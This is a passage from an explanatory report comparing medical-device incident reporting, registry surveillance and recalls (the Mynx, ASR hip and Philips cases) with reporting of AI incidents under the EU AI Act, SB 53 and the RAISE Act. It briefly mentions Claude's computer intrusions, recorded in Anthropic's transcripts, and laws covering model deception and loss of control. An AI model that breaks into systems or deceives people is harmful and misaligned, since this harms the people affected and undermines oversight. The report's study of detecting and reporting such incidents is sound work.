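Many health professionals don't know how to report, or that they should. In GAO's 1986 survey, 53% were unaware of the FDA's reporting system. More recently, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of several thousand health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm related to a device, while about 17% had ever reported it. Results varied widely between surveys. The share of incidents reported is probably lower than these figures suggest,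 because someone who encountered ten incidents and reported one counts as having reported.

Reporting also takes time, and a hospital's internal system may not send anything to the regulator. When the Australian regulator ran a pilot training programme at two health facilities, it found that staff believed an internal report would reach it automatically. Reports rose tenfold at one facility during the training but fell back to their old level the year after it ended. They did not rise at the other, where managers gave the programme little support. Evidence from two facilities is limited, but it suggests that training can fairly easily correct staff's ignorance for a while and that changing their habits is harder.

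Fear of blame can deter even people who know how to report. *Challenges to Reporting Medical Device-Associated Adverse Events* describes focus groups with 60 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and hospital administrators. One participant, talking about a new instrument, asked "Who will take the blame?" Another worried that colleagues might get in trouble. Companies have more to lose, since a report can lead to a recall or help someone who is suing them.

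Craig and colleagues also list the belief that reporting achieves nothing. GAO's 1997 findings suggest this belief was partly justified, because the FDA was receiving many more reports but wasn't making sure anyone resolved the problems. Hospitals have little reason to keep reporting faults if they never hear back.

AI companies could remove some of these obstacles more easily than hospitals can, because software could draft a report from the log with the time, version and actions filled in. But liability would remain an obstacle, and the company would still decide whether to send the report. Members of the public could report what the company doesn't, but Sidhu and colleagues found little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge do so.

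### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Three laws now define AI incidents that companies must report to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, while California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
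|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model | Same definition as California |
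| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Near misses | Not covered | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Status in December 2026 | Main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

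According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition in New York's law originally had a much higher threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version follows California.

All three triggers are narrower than the FDA's, which includes some malfunctions that harmed nobody. Malfunctions make up about 65% of the reports Everhart and colleagues analysed and 91% of those on AI-based devices. A rule limited to actual harm would have excluded nearly all the reports on AI-based devices, including the two about misdirected emergency alerts.

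Anthropic's hacking incidents would probably have fallen outside California's definition. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. Breaking into someone else's computer does not by itself meet the clause on deception, which also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. In the EU, a bank's loan model that discriminated illegally might trigger a report, but one that only rejected creditworthy customers would not.

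Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor. Sidhu and colleagues describe the argument that many harms that look insignificant separately can be severe in total. But companies would have to write all these reports, and officials would have to read them. This is a serious concern because a fourfold increase in manufacturers' reports to the FDA in the 1990s did not produce an early warning system. A short standard form for near misses, which software could sort, would reduce the work, but someone would still have to decide who acts on the results.

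The timing rules could also weaken these laws, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an event gives the company a reason not to search its logs. Regulators would need to decide whether a company becomes aware of an event when its system stores the evidence, when a monitor flags it, or when an employee reads the flag.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems asks for the dates when an incident began, ended and was detected. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form doesn't define these dates, so the "end" could be the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system. They describe a proposal to have reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. That would make it easier to calculate delays without treating estimates as known dates, which would be useful because 15.5% of the device reports had no usable date.

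Regulators also haven't settled how to count a repeated failure. If one model gives the same harmful answer to 10,000 people, that could count as one incident or 10,000. A single report might be the most useful way to describe the fault, but it would need to include the number of people affected, or a widespread failure would look like an isolated one.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, starting in January 2027, on the incidents it reviews. Until then, outsiders have little basis for judging how well developers comply. Even then, the totals will be hard to interpret, because a developer that has filed no reports may have had no incidents or may not have looked for any.

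## How scattered reports become a recognised signal

Someone at the maker or the regulator has to recognise that several reports describe the same fault. That person usually has no denominator for calculating a failure rate, so they compare reports about one product with reports about others.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Analysts call this disproportionality analysis. They look for a problem that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

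PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The letters stand for four counts of reports, shown here with invented numbers.

| | Reports naming the fault | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other devices | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The fault appears in 10% of the reports about the device and 1% of the reports about the others, so the ratio is 10. Analysts also check that the result is unlikely to be chance. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, for example, requires at least three reports of the problem, a ratio of at least 2, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio with a lower end above 1, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The chi-squared value measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. The device's fault meets these criteria easily, with a confidence interval of about 6 to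 16 and a chi-squared value of about 137.

Underreporting does not distort the ratio if it affects every product and problem equally. If people sent in only a tenth as many reports, about 2 of the 20 reports for the device would describe the fault, compared with 10 of the 1,000 for the others. The ratio would still be 10, but two reports are too few to count as a signal. In practice, underreporting is uneven, and publicity about a fault can raise the ratio by prompting people to report that fault but not others.

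Without a count of how often the device is used, the ratio can't measure how often it fails. Suppose the device was used a million times and all other devices combined were also used a million times, with 20 reports of the fault for the device and 100 for the others. The device's ratio could still be 10 if it generated very few reports about anything else, even though its reported failure rate was a fifth of the others'. Conversely, a device that fails ten times as often as its rivals in every way would have a ratio of about 1, because all kinds of report would rise together.

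Analysts therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. According to *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*, such an analysis can suggest a hypothesis but can't estimate the real risk or establish a cause. *Safety of lecanemab in real-world patients with Alzheimer's disease* followed patients taking the drug to measure how often side effects occurred per year of treatment, and used reporting ratios only for screening.

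The ratio also depends on people describing the same fault in the same way. If staff filed half of the 20 reports under "user error", the ratio would fall from 10 to 5.

The number of reports about a device can establish little by itself, as the TruDi Navigation System illustrates. This AI-assisted device tracks a surgeon's instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021. The FDA received at least 100 over the next four years or so, about nine times as many per year.

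That increase deserves investigation, particularly as at least ten of the reports describe injuries. But Reuters doesn't say how many operations used the device in each period. A ninefold rise in operations would explain the whole increase, and so might a greater willingness to report. A disproportionality analysis wouldn't help much, because there are only eight earlier reports for comparison. The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence connecting the AI to any injury. A count of operations by software version would show whether reports had become more common per operation, though not what caused the injuries.

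### How underreporting delays a signal

Imagine a product that fails once in 10,000 uses and that people use 1,000 times a day, so it fails about once every ten days. The regulator recognises a fault after five reports. If people report every failure, this takes about 50 days. If they report a tenth of failures, it takes about 500 days, by which time 50 failures have occurred. In general:

Days to a signal = reports needed / (uses per day × failure rate × share of failures reported)

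| Share of failures reported | Average days until the fifth report | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 |
| 1% | 5,000 (nearly 14 years) | 500 |

The share of failures reported is out of all failures, including those nobody notices. Under the invented values used earlier to calculate P, only about 4.3% of failures led to a report, so five reports would take about 1,170 days. These waits are averages, and with so few reports the actual wait can vary widely. If people report a tenth of failures, the wait will be between about 200 and 915 days nine times out of ten.

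With more users, reports arrive sooner, but it takes just as many failures to produce them. An AI service with 10 million uses a day and the same failure rate would have 1,000 failures a day. If users reported a tenth of them, the fifth report would arrive in little more than an hour, again after about 50 failures. At that scale, delays in forwarding reports do more damage than a shortage of reports. If the maker took 180 days to forward them, as some device makers have, another 180,000 failures would occur in the meantime.

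Also, five reports are enough only if nothing else produces similar ones. In the original example, with a tenth of failures reported, the fault adds about 0.3 reports a month. If the product already attracts ten similar complaints a month from harmless causes, nobody would notice the increase.

### Whether reports come before recalls

If this process worked well, reports would build up before a recall. One lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm, expected reports to rise before a recall and fall afterwards, while another expected most of the rise to come after it. They compared US recalls begun between 2019 and 2021 with reports filed in the year before and the year after each recall.

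About 800 of roughly 2,600 recalls, or 31%, had no reports in either year. For the other 1,800, the average number of reports had three peaks. The smallest came about three months before the recall and may have been random variation. Another came about five months after the recall, and by far the largest came nearly a year after. The lawyers concluded that reports are a poor guide to future recalls.

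They could match reports to recalls only by product, using the number the FDA assigns when it authorises a device. The two databases describe faults in different terms. A report might mention a battery problem, for example, while the recall notice gives the cause as "process control". Some of the matched reports therefore concern faults unrelated to the recall. The lawyers argue that unrelated reports would be spread evenly over the two years, and the low counts between the peaks suggest there were few of them.

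That is a reasonable defence, but the analysis has other problems. It left out about a third of recalls because they had no product number. Some products had several recalls, so the same report could count as both after one recall and before another. A few products could also have shaped the average, because one company can file a large number of reports. The glucose monitor maker, for example, sent in thousands of late reports in the month of its recall.

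The lawyers guess that the late peak may occur because customers report a fault only after repeated recall letters, the maker extends the recall to more products, or the FDA presses the maker to report more events.

Reports could also have influenced recalls without peaking beforehand. A maker might act on five clear reports, which would hardly affect the average. But in the 800 recalls without any reports, the maker must have learned of the fault in some other way, perhaps from its own tests or from complaints that it did not pass on.

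In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them. The researchers searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports on medical devices, and a collection of safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Makers use these notices to announce corrective action.

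| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and safety notices | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Safety notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither database. Ren and colleagues counted any record published by August 2024, whether before or after the recall, so these devices lacked even the late reports that followed many recalls in the law firm's analysis.

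The true number could be lower than 22, because Ren and colleagues searched by maker and device name and would have missed records that used other names. Counts of recalled AI devices also vary. Reuters cites a 2025 study that linked 60 devices to 182 recalls. Its count may differ because it used a different list or later data.

Reports carry some information about recalls. Makers recalled 17% of the devices that appeared only in MAUDE, about six times the share for devices that appeared in neither database. The figures were even higher for devices with safety notices, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a notice about a corrective action may be the European announcement of the same recall.

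A hospital or researcher relying on public reports would therefore have had no warning of about half the faults that led to recalls of AI devices. The makers found these faults anyway, fairly quickly in many cases. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. But the recalls don't show how many faults the makers missed.

### What prompts regulators and makers to act

Reports seem to matter more when the regulator issues the warning. Noam Tau and Daniel Shepshelovich examined 93 safety communications that the FDA published between 2011 and 2019. According to *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020), reports from patients, health professionals or manufacturers prompted 44 of them. Another 32 began with the FDA's own work, such as routine inspections or the discovery that a company was selling a device without authorisation.

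This is compatible with the law firm's finding. The FDA chose these 93 cases as worth a public warning, whereas the law firm counted thousands of recalls, many presumably for minor defects that a maker could find on its own. Reports may be most useful for serious, visible harm. Tau and Shepshelovich found that direct reports prompted communications involving a risk of death more often than other sources did.

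The warnings came a median of ten years after authorisation for moderate- and high-risk devices. Some of the faults may have developed or become known only after years of use, so the ten-year figure doesn't measure how long faults went undetected. In about half the cases, the FDA only advised users to be careful or watchful. It requested recalls for 32 devices.

Device makers can have enough reports to act and still wait. *Product Recall Decisions in Medical Device Supply Chains* (Mukherjee and Sinha, 2017) combined millions of device reports with recall records to study when companies react too little or too much. Companies were more likely to under-react when many of the complaints had little to do with a real fault. Reports of severe harm made over-reaction more likely, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

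Older and widely used devices collect many routine complaints, so a new fault is harder to see. Sinha said in the Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota study finds companies inclined to wait too long* (2017) that there are always some complaints, and that executives need training to recognise when the pattern has changed. This plausibly explains how a company could delay in good faith. But deciding that a company under-reacted requires a judgement about when it should have acted, so the finding that companies under-react is less certain than a count of days would be.

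Money may also affect how soon companies recall a device. In a later study by Mukherjee and colleagues, described in Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *Health Innovation Professor's Research Finds CEO Stock Ownership Affects Medical Device Recall*, a 2% increase in a chief executive's share of the company was associated with recalls starting 26 days later. Companies whose chief executives own more stock may differ in other ways, and Mukherjee allows that the delay could be unintentional. Still, the finding suggests that better statistics alone won't make companies act sooner.

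Some device makers took little interest in evidence from outside. Zian Tseng, a heart specialist in San Francisco, led a project that examined sudden cardiac deaths in the city and found problems such as flat batteries and broken wires in 11 implanted pacemakers or defibrillators. None of those devices had been recalled as of February 2017. Tseng told the Star Tribune that some of the companies were very dismissive and that some showed no interest until the findings were published.

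### Searching a registry on a schedule

Active surveillance avoids the wait for reports. It works best with a registry, a database that records every patient who receives a certain kind of treatment, including those for whom nothing goes wrong.

Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, tested a surveillance system called DELTA on the Mynx, a device that seals the hole in a leg artery after a heart procedure. DELTA searched a US registry that covers about 90% of procedures to open blocked heart arteries. It paired each Mynx patient with a similar patient who had received another sealing device, using 15 characteristics such as age, diabetes and kidney function. Every three months, it added new patients and compared complications in the two groups. It raised an alert if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance,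 after adjusting for the extra false alarms that repeated checks produce.

Among 73,124 Mynx patients treated between January 2011 and September 2013, 1.2% had a complication such as bleeding at the artery, compared with 0.8% of the matched patients. The first alerts came within the first 12 months of monitoring. Resnic and colleagues then found the same problems in a separate group of 48,992 patients treated later.

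Individual hospitals could hardly have noticed this difference. *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, a follow-up by Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, covered 109,857 Mynx patients at 1,479 centres, or about 74 per centre over more than four years. At the rates in that study, an average centre would expect 0.9 complications with the Mynx and 0.5 with other devices. Incident reports would not have helped much either, because bleeding is a known complication of every device of this kind.

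The follow-up added patients from July 2009 on and found that DELTA could have raised the alert a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2010. Doctors used another 24,949 Mynx devices during that year. At an excess complication rate of about 0.47 percentage points, that means roughly 117 extra complications.

Majithia and colleagues also estimate that a recall at the first alert might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. This looks too high as an estimate of extra harm, since applying the same excess rate to all 109,857 patients gives about 516. Their estimate may include complications that patients would also have had with another device.

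Resnic and colleagues already suspected the Mynx when they began, so the study is stronger evidence that DELTA can confirm a suspicion quickly than that it can find an unsuspected product among thousands. Matching can't remove every difference between patients, and the registry did not record exactly where doctors had punctured the artery. It also did not record complications after patients left hospital.

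The alert did not lead to a recall, and by February 2017, more than five years after the data first crossed the threshold, the FDA had not called for one or for a change to the device's label. The manufacturer defended the product. An editorial published with the study recommended warning doctors but leaving the Mynx on sale, partly because it suits some patients better than the alternatives. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully established what should happen after an alert, and recommend deciding in advance what level of risk requires action.

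Hauser, Mugglin and colleagues (2012), in *Early Detection of an Underperforming Implantable Cardiovascular Device*, tested a similar method on a fault that did end in a recall. The Sprint Fidelis was a wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart. In records from three medical centres, 84 of 1,035 Fidelis wires had failed (8.1%), compared with 23 of 1,675 wires of another model (1.4%). Hauser and colleagues replayed the records month by month through an automated tool, which raised a lasting alert 13 months after the first implant, two years before the Fidelis left the market. When they compared only similar patients, the alert came after 22 months, still more than a year before the recall.

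This was a simulation by researchers who knew which wire was faulty. A tool that checked hundreds of fault-free products every month would also raise false alarms.

### The warning about the ASR hip

Australia's joint replacement registry is a test case because it raised a warning about a hip implant while surgeons were still using it. The implant was the ASR, a metal hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. One version capped the top of the thighbone (called resurfacing), and the other replaced it. The registry records revisions, which are operations to replace or repair an implant. It classed an implant as an outlier if its revision rate was more than twice that of comparable implants and the difference was statistically significant.

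The dates come mainly from the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, which reports on a Senate inquiry, and from *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), an article by the registry's representative at that inquiry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Surgeons in Australia begin using the resurfacing version |
| 2006 | The registry publishes its first concerns about that version |
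| September 2007 | The registry tells the regulator that it is an outlier, and the maker proposes extra training for surgeons |
| May–June 2008 | The regulator's expert group reviews the data and supports the training |
| September 2008 | The registry warns the regulator about the total replacement version too |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

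The withdrawal came 27 months after the registry reported the resurfacing version as an outlier, and 15 months after it warned about the other version. The worldwide recall came eight months later. By then, surgeons had implanted the ASR in about 93,000 people, more than 5,500 of them in Australia.

Incident reports were much slower. By the time of the inquiry, the Australian regulator had received 401 reports about the ASR from the manufacturer, only 69 of them before the withdrawal. Another 193 came as a batch of summaries covering the first three months of 2011. The reports alone would have given little evidence of a problem when the registry's evidence was already strong.

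Much of the delay happened after the regulator had the evidence. In February 2008, it asked the registry to resend the 2007 data, and its expert group did not review them until at least eight months after the first warning. The group at first thought the implant might be difficult to fit, a reasonable theory that explains the decision to train surgeons. But by May 2008, the manufacturer itself had told the regulator that the revision rate was unacceptable. After June 2008, the group didn't meet for almost 18 months, while the regulator reviewed its own process for handling registry data. When the group met again, some members called the regulator's earlier actions too weak and too slow.

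One woman received the resurfacing version in November 2008, 14 months after the registry reported it as an outlier. She became seriously ill but did not connect her illness with the implant until she and her partner saw a television programme about it.

The warning had some effect before the withdrawal. Sales fell sharply once surgeons had to take the training to get the implant, which many were reluctant to do. Graves argues that the registry substantially reduced the use of the ASR in Australia and helped make Australia the first country to remove the implant. Graves was defending the registry's work, but events in Britain support the claim. The 2009 report of the registry for England and Wales named the ASR as the resurfacing implant with the highest revision rate, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. That registry informed the UK regulator of its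 findings in May 2010, according to the Health Sciences Authority's *Recall of medical devices*, but the implant stayed on sale in the UK until the worldwide recall.

By the time of the inquiry, the registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates, and 15 of them had left the market after review. Some of the others may be the best choice for particular patients despite their revision rates. But some were probably waiting for a decision, since the expert group discussed only ten of the roughly 30 implants it had to consider in December 2009.

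The registry now screens implants in three stages, according to *Data Resource Profile*. A program flags unusually high revision rates, registry staff check whether differences between patients could explain them, and an independent panel of surgeons decides which implants to name in the annual report. This should reduce false alarms. The registry cannot withdraw a product itself, because that remains the regulator's job.

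### What AI logs share with registries

Like a registry, an AI log can supply the denominator and the version, but it often lacks outcomes.

| Information | Incident reports | Registry | AI log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product or version used | Often | Yes | Yes, if the operator records it |
| What happened afterwards | Only in reported cases | Yes, for the outcomes it tracks | Usually only after linking to other records |
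| Results for rival products | Reports only | Yes | No |

Suppose a company's AI system completes 1,000 tasks a day, and users undo two of the results with the old version and four with the new one. After 20 days of each version, the log would contain 40 undone results for the old version and 80 for the new one, out of 20,000 tasks each. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company could also assign the two versions to users at random, so that it would not need to match similar users the way DELTA matched patients.

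However, users may undo correct work because they have changed their minds, and they may keep wrong work because it looks right. An undone result is therefore a much weaker sign of failure than a revision operation is for a hip implant. A company could track complaints, corrections and overruled decisions as early warnings, but it would need to check the outcomes of at least a sample of tasks to learn whether these measures rise and fall with real failures.

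This problem is smaller when the log contains the harmful act, as Anthropic's transcripts of Claude's intrusions did. A company could run scheduled searches for such failures with the data it already has. In the example of one failure in 10,000 uses, a search that found every failure would bring the time to a signal back down from 500 days to 50, plus the wait for the next search.

Comparing versions can also miss a fault that they all share. The joint registry had a similar weakness because it compared each implant with others of the same type. Graves noted growing evidence that some other metal-on-metal hips were also performing worse than hips made of other materials. If all metal-on-metal hips had been equally bad, none would have stood out from the rest. An AI company that holds only its own logs can't compare its product with a rival's, so it may take a high failure rate for normal.

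A registry also pools outcomes from many hospitals, whereas the records of an AI system are often split between its supplier and its users. If a diagnostic model harmed one additional patient in 200, a single hospital would find the harm as hard to detect as the Mynx's extra complications. Detection would be easier if the hospitals or the supplier combined the model's scores with patients' outcomes.

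## Whether recalls remove faulty devices from use

Once a maker accepts that its device is faulty, it still has to find the devices, tell people what to do about them and check that they did it. In the United States the maker does most of this work and the FDA oversees it. The steps usually come in this order, though some overlap.

| Step | Who acts | What they check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
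| Decision | Usually the maker | Whether the fault endangers health or breaks the law | The maker delays, or doesn't know about the fault |
| Strategy | The maker, with comments from the FDA | Whom to notify, how, and whether to warn the public | The maker can reject the FDA's advice |
| Notice | The maker | Who received it and who replied | It reaches the wrong person, or nobody reads it |
| Effectiveness checks | The maker | Whether customers acted on the notice | Makers can skip them unless the FDA mandated the recall |
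| Audit checks | The FDA or a contractor | The same, for a small sample of customers | Staff skip them or judge similar cases differently |
| Completion | The maker | Whether it has dealt with every device it could reasonably expect to recover | Some users or devices can't be found |
| Termination | The FDA | Whether the maker made all reasonable efforts | It comes late, and devices may still be in use |

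### From the decision to the notice

GAO counted 3,934 recalls for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The maker had identified the problem in 3,788 of them (96%) and the FDA in 145 (4%). The FDA formally requested the one remaining recall and mandated none. Congress gave the FDA the power to mandate recalls in 1990, and the agency has used it four times, most recently in 1992.

The 96% figure is weak evidence of how quickly makers act, because a maker that waits years before recalling a device can still count as having identified the problem. Makers can be slow to act even under pressure from the FDA. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a blanket for warming hypothermia patients had burned some of them and that the maker had not reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the maker began a recall that December.

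The FDA can recommend changes to a maker's recall strategy but can't require them. In one case, the maker wanted only to revise a device's instructions, while the FDA thought it should remove the device. The maker agreed after emails and several conference calls. Other makers told doctors about a recall but saw no need to tell patients. The FDA can publish its own warning, but some groups GAO interviewed said conflicting messages leave people unsure how serious a fault is. Mandating the recall would give the FDA control of the strategy, but officials consider that procedure too slow and costly to use routinely.

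In 2020, the FDA took an average of 45 business days to classify a recall as class I, the most dangerous class. In 2024, the average was 32. In November 2024, the FDA began issuing early alerts about some types of device, and it issued one of these alerts three business days after the recall began.

A recall's class affects how thoroughly the maker should check its customers. According to a 2011 GAO report, the FDA generally recommended contacting all affected customers in a class I recall, 10% in class II and 2% in class III. Class II accounts for 88% of recent recalls, so under those recommendations the maker would contact only 10% of affected customers in most recalls.

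Customers who receive a notice may still have trouble finding the device. Some hospitals told GAO in 2011 that they had to search their stock by hand, sometimes at several sites. Manufacturers often sent the notice to the department that had taken delivery of the device, which could not always act on it.

### Checking that customers acted

For the 2011 report, GAO examined 53 class I recalls and 2,196 forms on which FDA investigators had recorded audit checks. Investigators were supposed to contact 2% to 10% of affected customers. In 17 of the 45 recalls they audited, they made fewer checks than the FDA had assigned.

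The checks found serious problems. The maker of one defibrillator, a machine that restarts the heart with an electric shock, told owners to replace the batteries and update the software. Investigators contacted 67 owners and found problems with 35, most of whom had not received the notice or had not followed it. In 29 of these cases, the investigator recorded taking action, such as giving the owner the notice.

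Investigators disagreed about what counted as a failed recall. In a recall of an implanted drug pump, 14 of the 68 doctors investigators contacted had not received the notice or didn't remember it. Investigators judged the recall ineffective in eight of these cases and effective in the other six. According to GAO, the FDA has since clarified the form investigators fill in, which now lets them record whether the maker or the customer was at fault.

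FDA officials told GAO in 2025 that they often skip in-person audit checks and reviews of makers' status reports because they lack staff. The FDA asks makers to state in these reports how many customers have responded and how many devices have come back. It may therefore have unread evidence that a recall is failing, much like a company that doesn't read its logs.

The FDA tried to hire three more people for recall work and a fourth on contract, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the hiring. GAO recommended that the health department determine how many staff the FDA needs for recalls and whether the FDA should have more power over manufacturers' recall strategies. GAO listed both as open in May 2026.

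### What closing a recall means

When GAO did its analysis, 2,433 of the 3,934 recalls (62%) were still ongoing. Makers had begun 880 of the ongoing recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, so those had been open for at least two years. The FDA had terminated 1,408 recalls, and another 93 were complete but not yet terminated. This suggests that most open recalls remained open because the maker had not finished, rather than because the FDA had yet to terminate them.

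Among the 98 class I recalls that the FDA had terminated, the median time from start to termination was 610 business days, or nearly two and a half years. On average, makers took about 370 business days to complete these recalls, and the FDA took another 263 to terminate them. The typical class I recall probably takes longer, because these figures leave out recalls that are still open.

The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of completion. It missed this target for 74% of terminated recalls, even though GAO allowed 90 business days (more than four months). The figure was 51% for recalls begun between 2005 and 2009.

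When the FDA terminates a recall, it reviews whether the maker has fixed the cause of the fault, so delaying that review can be dangerous. A late termination may do little harm if the maker has already removed the devices, but it can make a repaired device look unsafe. One industry group told GAO that patients might choose a worse treatment as a result.

GAO's 2011 report describes a manufacturer that recalled a device that holds the spine in place, because the device's screws were coming loose. The manufacturer removed all the devices, put a revised version on sale in April 2006 and the next month asked the FDA to terminate the recall. The FDA did not inspect the factory until September 2007, when it found that the fix was inadequate. By then the agency had received five reports of patients who needed surgery because of continuing problems with the device. The manufacturer began a second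 recall in May 2009.

Termination formally closes a recall, but it doesn't measure how many faulty devices remain in use. After a 2012 law required clearer criteria, the FDA set thresholds for the share of devices it expects makers to correct or remove. The thresholds depend on the class of recall, and the FDA also considers how long the device has been on sale and whether people use it up. GAO's 2025 report analyses recall dates and statuses, but not how many devices makers recovered or how often they met the thresholds.

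### How many devices makers recover

GAO's 2011 report examined 53 class I recalls, of which 40 were complete or terminated. Makers had corrected or removed every device in 19 of those 40 but not in the other 21, where recovery rates varied widely.

| Device | Fault | Devices recalled | Corrected or removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Valve failure | 277 | 276 | 99.6% |
| Implanted defibrillator | Possible short circuit | 14,010 | 13,839 | 98.8% |
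| Pacemaker | Seal could let moisture in | 23,987 | 22,255 | 92.8% |
| Endoscopic injector | Could inject into a vital organ | 9,984 | 4,114 | 41.2% |
| Insulin syringe | Wrong label, leading to a wrong dose | 471,000 | 61,351 | 13.0% |
| Heating pad | Fires and burns | 408,599 | 119 | 0.03% |

Makers had the most success recalling expensive equipment and implants, whose owners are easier to trace. The missing ventilator had been at a nursing home, and its disappearance led to a police report. The missing pacemakers and defibrillators had no implant records, so some patients may have had a faulty implant without anyone knowing whom to warn.

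A recall can have a low recovery rate even when few people are still using the device. The syringe maker thought most of the missing syringes had been used or thrown away. However, a mislabelled syringe that was used may already have caused harm.

The maker of the heating pads began its recall six years after manufacturing them and assumed that most had been thrown away. If even 5% of the missing pads were still in homes, about 20,000 fire hazards would remain. A survey of buyers would have tested the assumption.

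These figures show that a recall can be complete even when most of the devices are unaccounted for. They don't give a national recovery rate, because they are old and GAO chose recalls from the four FDA offices with the most files available.

### The Philips recall

Philips recalled its breathing machines in June 2021 because of the crumbling foam. The FDA said that as many as 15 million machines with the foam had been sold since 2009, according to ProPublica. Philips put the number covered by the recall at 5.5 million, according to MassDevice. The lower figure may leave out machines that people had stopped using.

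Philips asked patients to register their machines and planned to replace them on a first-come, first-served basis. It did not have enough replacements and expected to take at least a year to make them. In the meantime, patients had to choose between breathing in foam particles and leaving a serious sleep disorder untreated. Philips at first told users of the sleep machines to stop using them, but added advice to consult a doctor after doctors warned about the risks of stopping treatment.

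*Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* (Belkora, Fields and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US health service for veterans handled the recall. The service used its purchasing records to identify 725,145 veterans who probably had a recalled machine. It emailed them in August 2021, and after three attempts 51% had opened a message. It then prepared letters for 201,884 people it could not reach by email. The effort was well organised and the service already knew its patients, but opening an email does not mean that a veteran replaced the machine.

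The health service also thought the sickest patients should get replacements first. Its doctors sorted veterans by risk, giving priority to those with symptoms, older machines or visible foam particles. Philips's queue instead depended on when people registered, which favoured those who heard about the recall early.

By March 2022, nine months into the recall, people had registered about 2.6 million machines in the United States and Philips had shipped just over 650,000 replacements, according to Respiratory Therapy. That month the FDA ordered Philips to notify users again, saying that many were probably unaware of the danger. The agency estimated that only half of the people with recalled machines had registered, according to Drugwatch's *FDA* (2022).

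Philips's published figures also overstated its progress. Until April 2023 its website listed 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits". The FDA pointed out that this total included kits Philips had sent to its own repair centres, so the number that had reached patients was much lower.

Some of the repairs introduced new faults:

- In repaired ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the flow of air, and Philips found traces of the old foam in some machines, according to FDA's *FAQs on Philips Respironics Ventilator, BiPAP Machine, and CPAP Machine Recalls*.
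- Some repaired sleep machines had incorrect or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver treatment with the wrong prescription, as the FDA announced in April 2023.
- A supplier made programming errors while repairing other sleep machines, which could make them run in the wrong mode. The FDA lists three injuries and no deaths.

The last two faults are notable because replacing the foam had nothing to do with software, but repairing the machines meant reprogramming them, which could introduce new errors.

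In 2024 a federal court approved an agreement that required Philips to follow a plan for finishing the recall. According to the FDA, the plan required Philips to make several attempts to contact patients or their equipment suppliers when it needed something from them, such as a serial number. U.S. registration of the sleep machines closed at the end of 2024, according to Philips' *Sleep & Respiratory Care* (2021), a web page the company has since updated.

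Philips announced that it had completed the plan's required steps for sleep machines in July 2026 and for ventilators that October, more than five years after the recall began. It reported helping 2.685 million US sleep patients and dealing with 102,000 ventilators, the same as the numbers of registrations it counted as "actionable". A registration is actionable only if Philips has the information it needs, so the counts exclude people who never registered or whose details were incomplete. Some people it helped received money instead of a machine, and the figures don't show how many old machines are still in use.

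The share of all affected Americans who got a remedy is uncertain. The FDA estimated that the 2.6 million machines registered by March 2022 were half of those recalled in the US. If so, about 5.2 million US machines were recalled, and Philips has dealt with a little over half of them. But Philips gave a total of 5.5 million for the whole recall, which would leave only about 300,000 machines outside the US, so either the FDA underestimated the share registered or Philips's total was too low. Many of the unregistered machines had probably already been replaced or abandoned.

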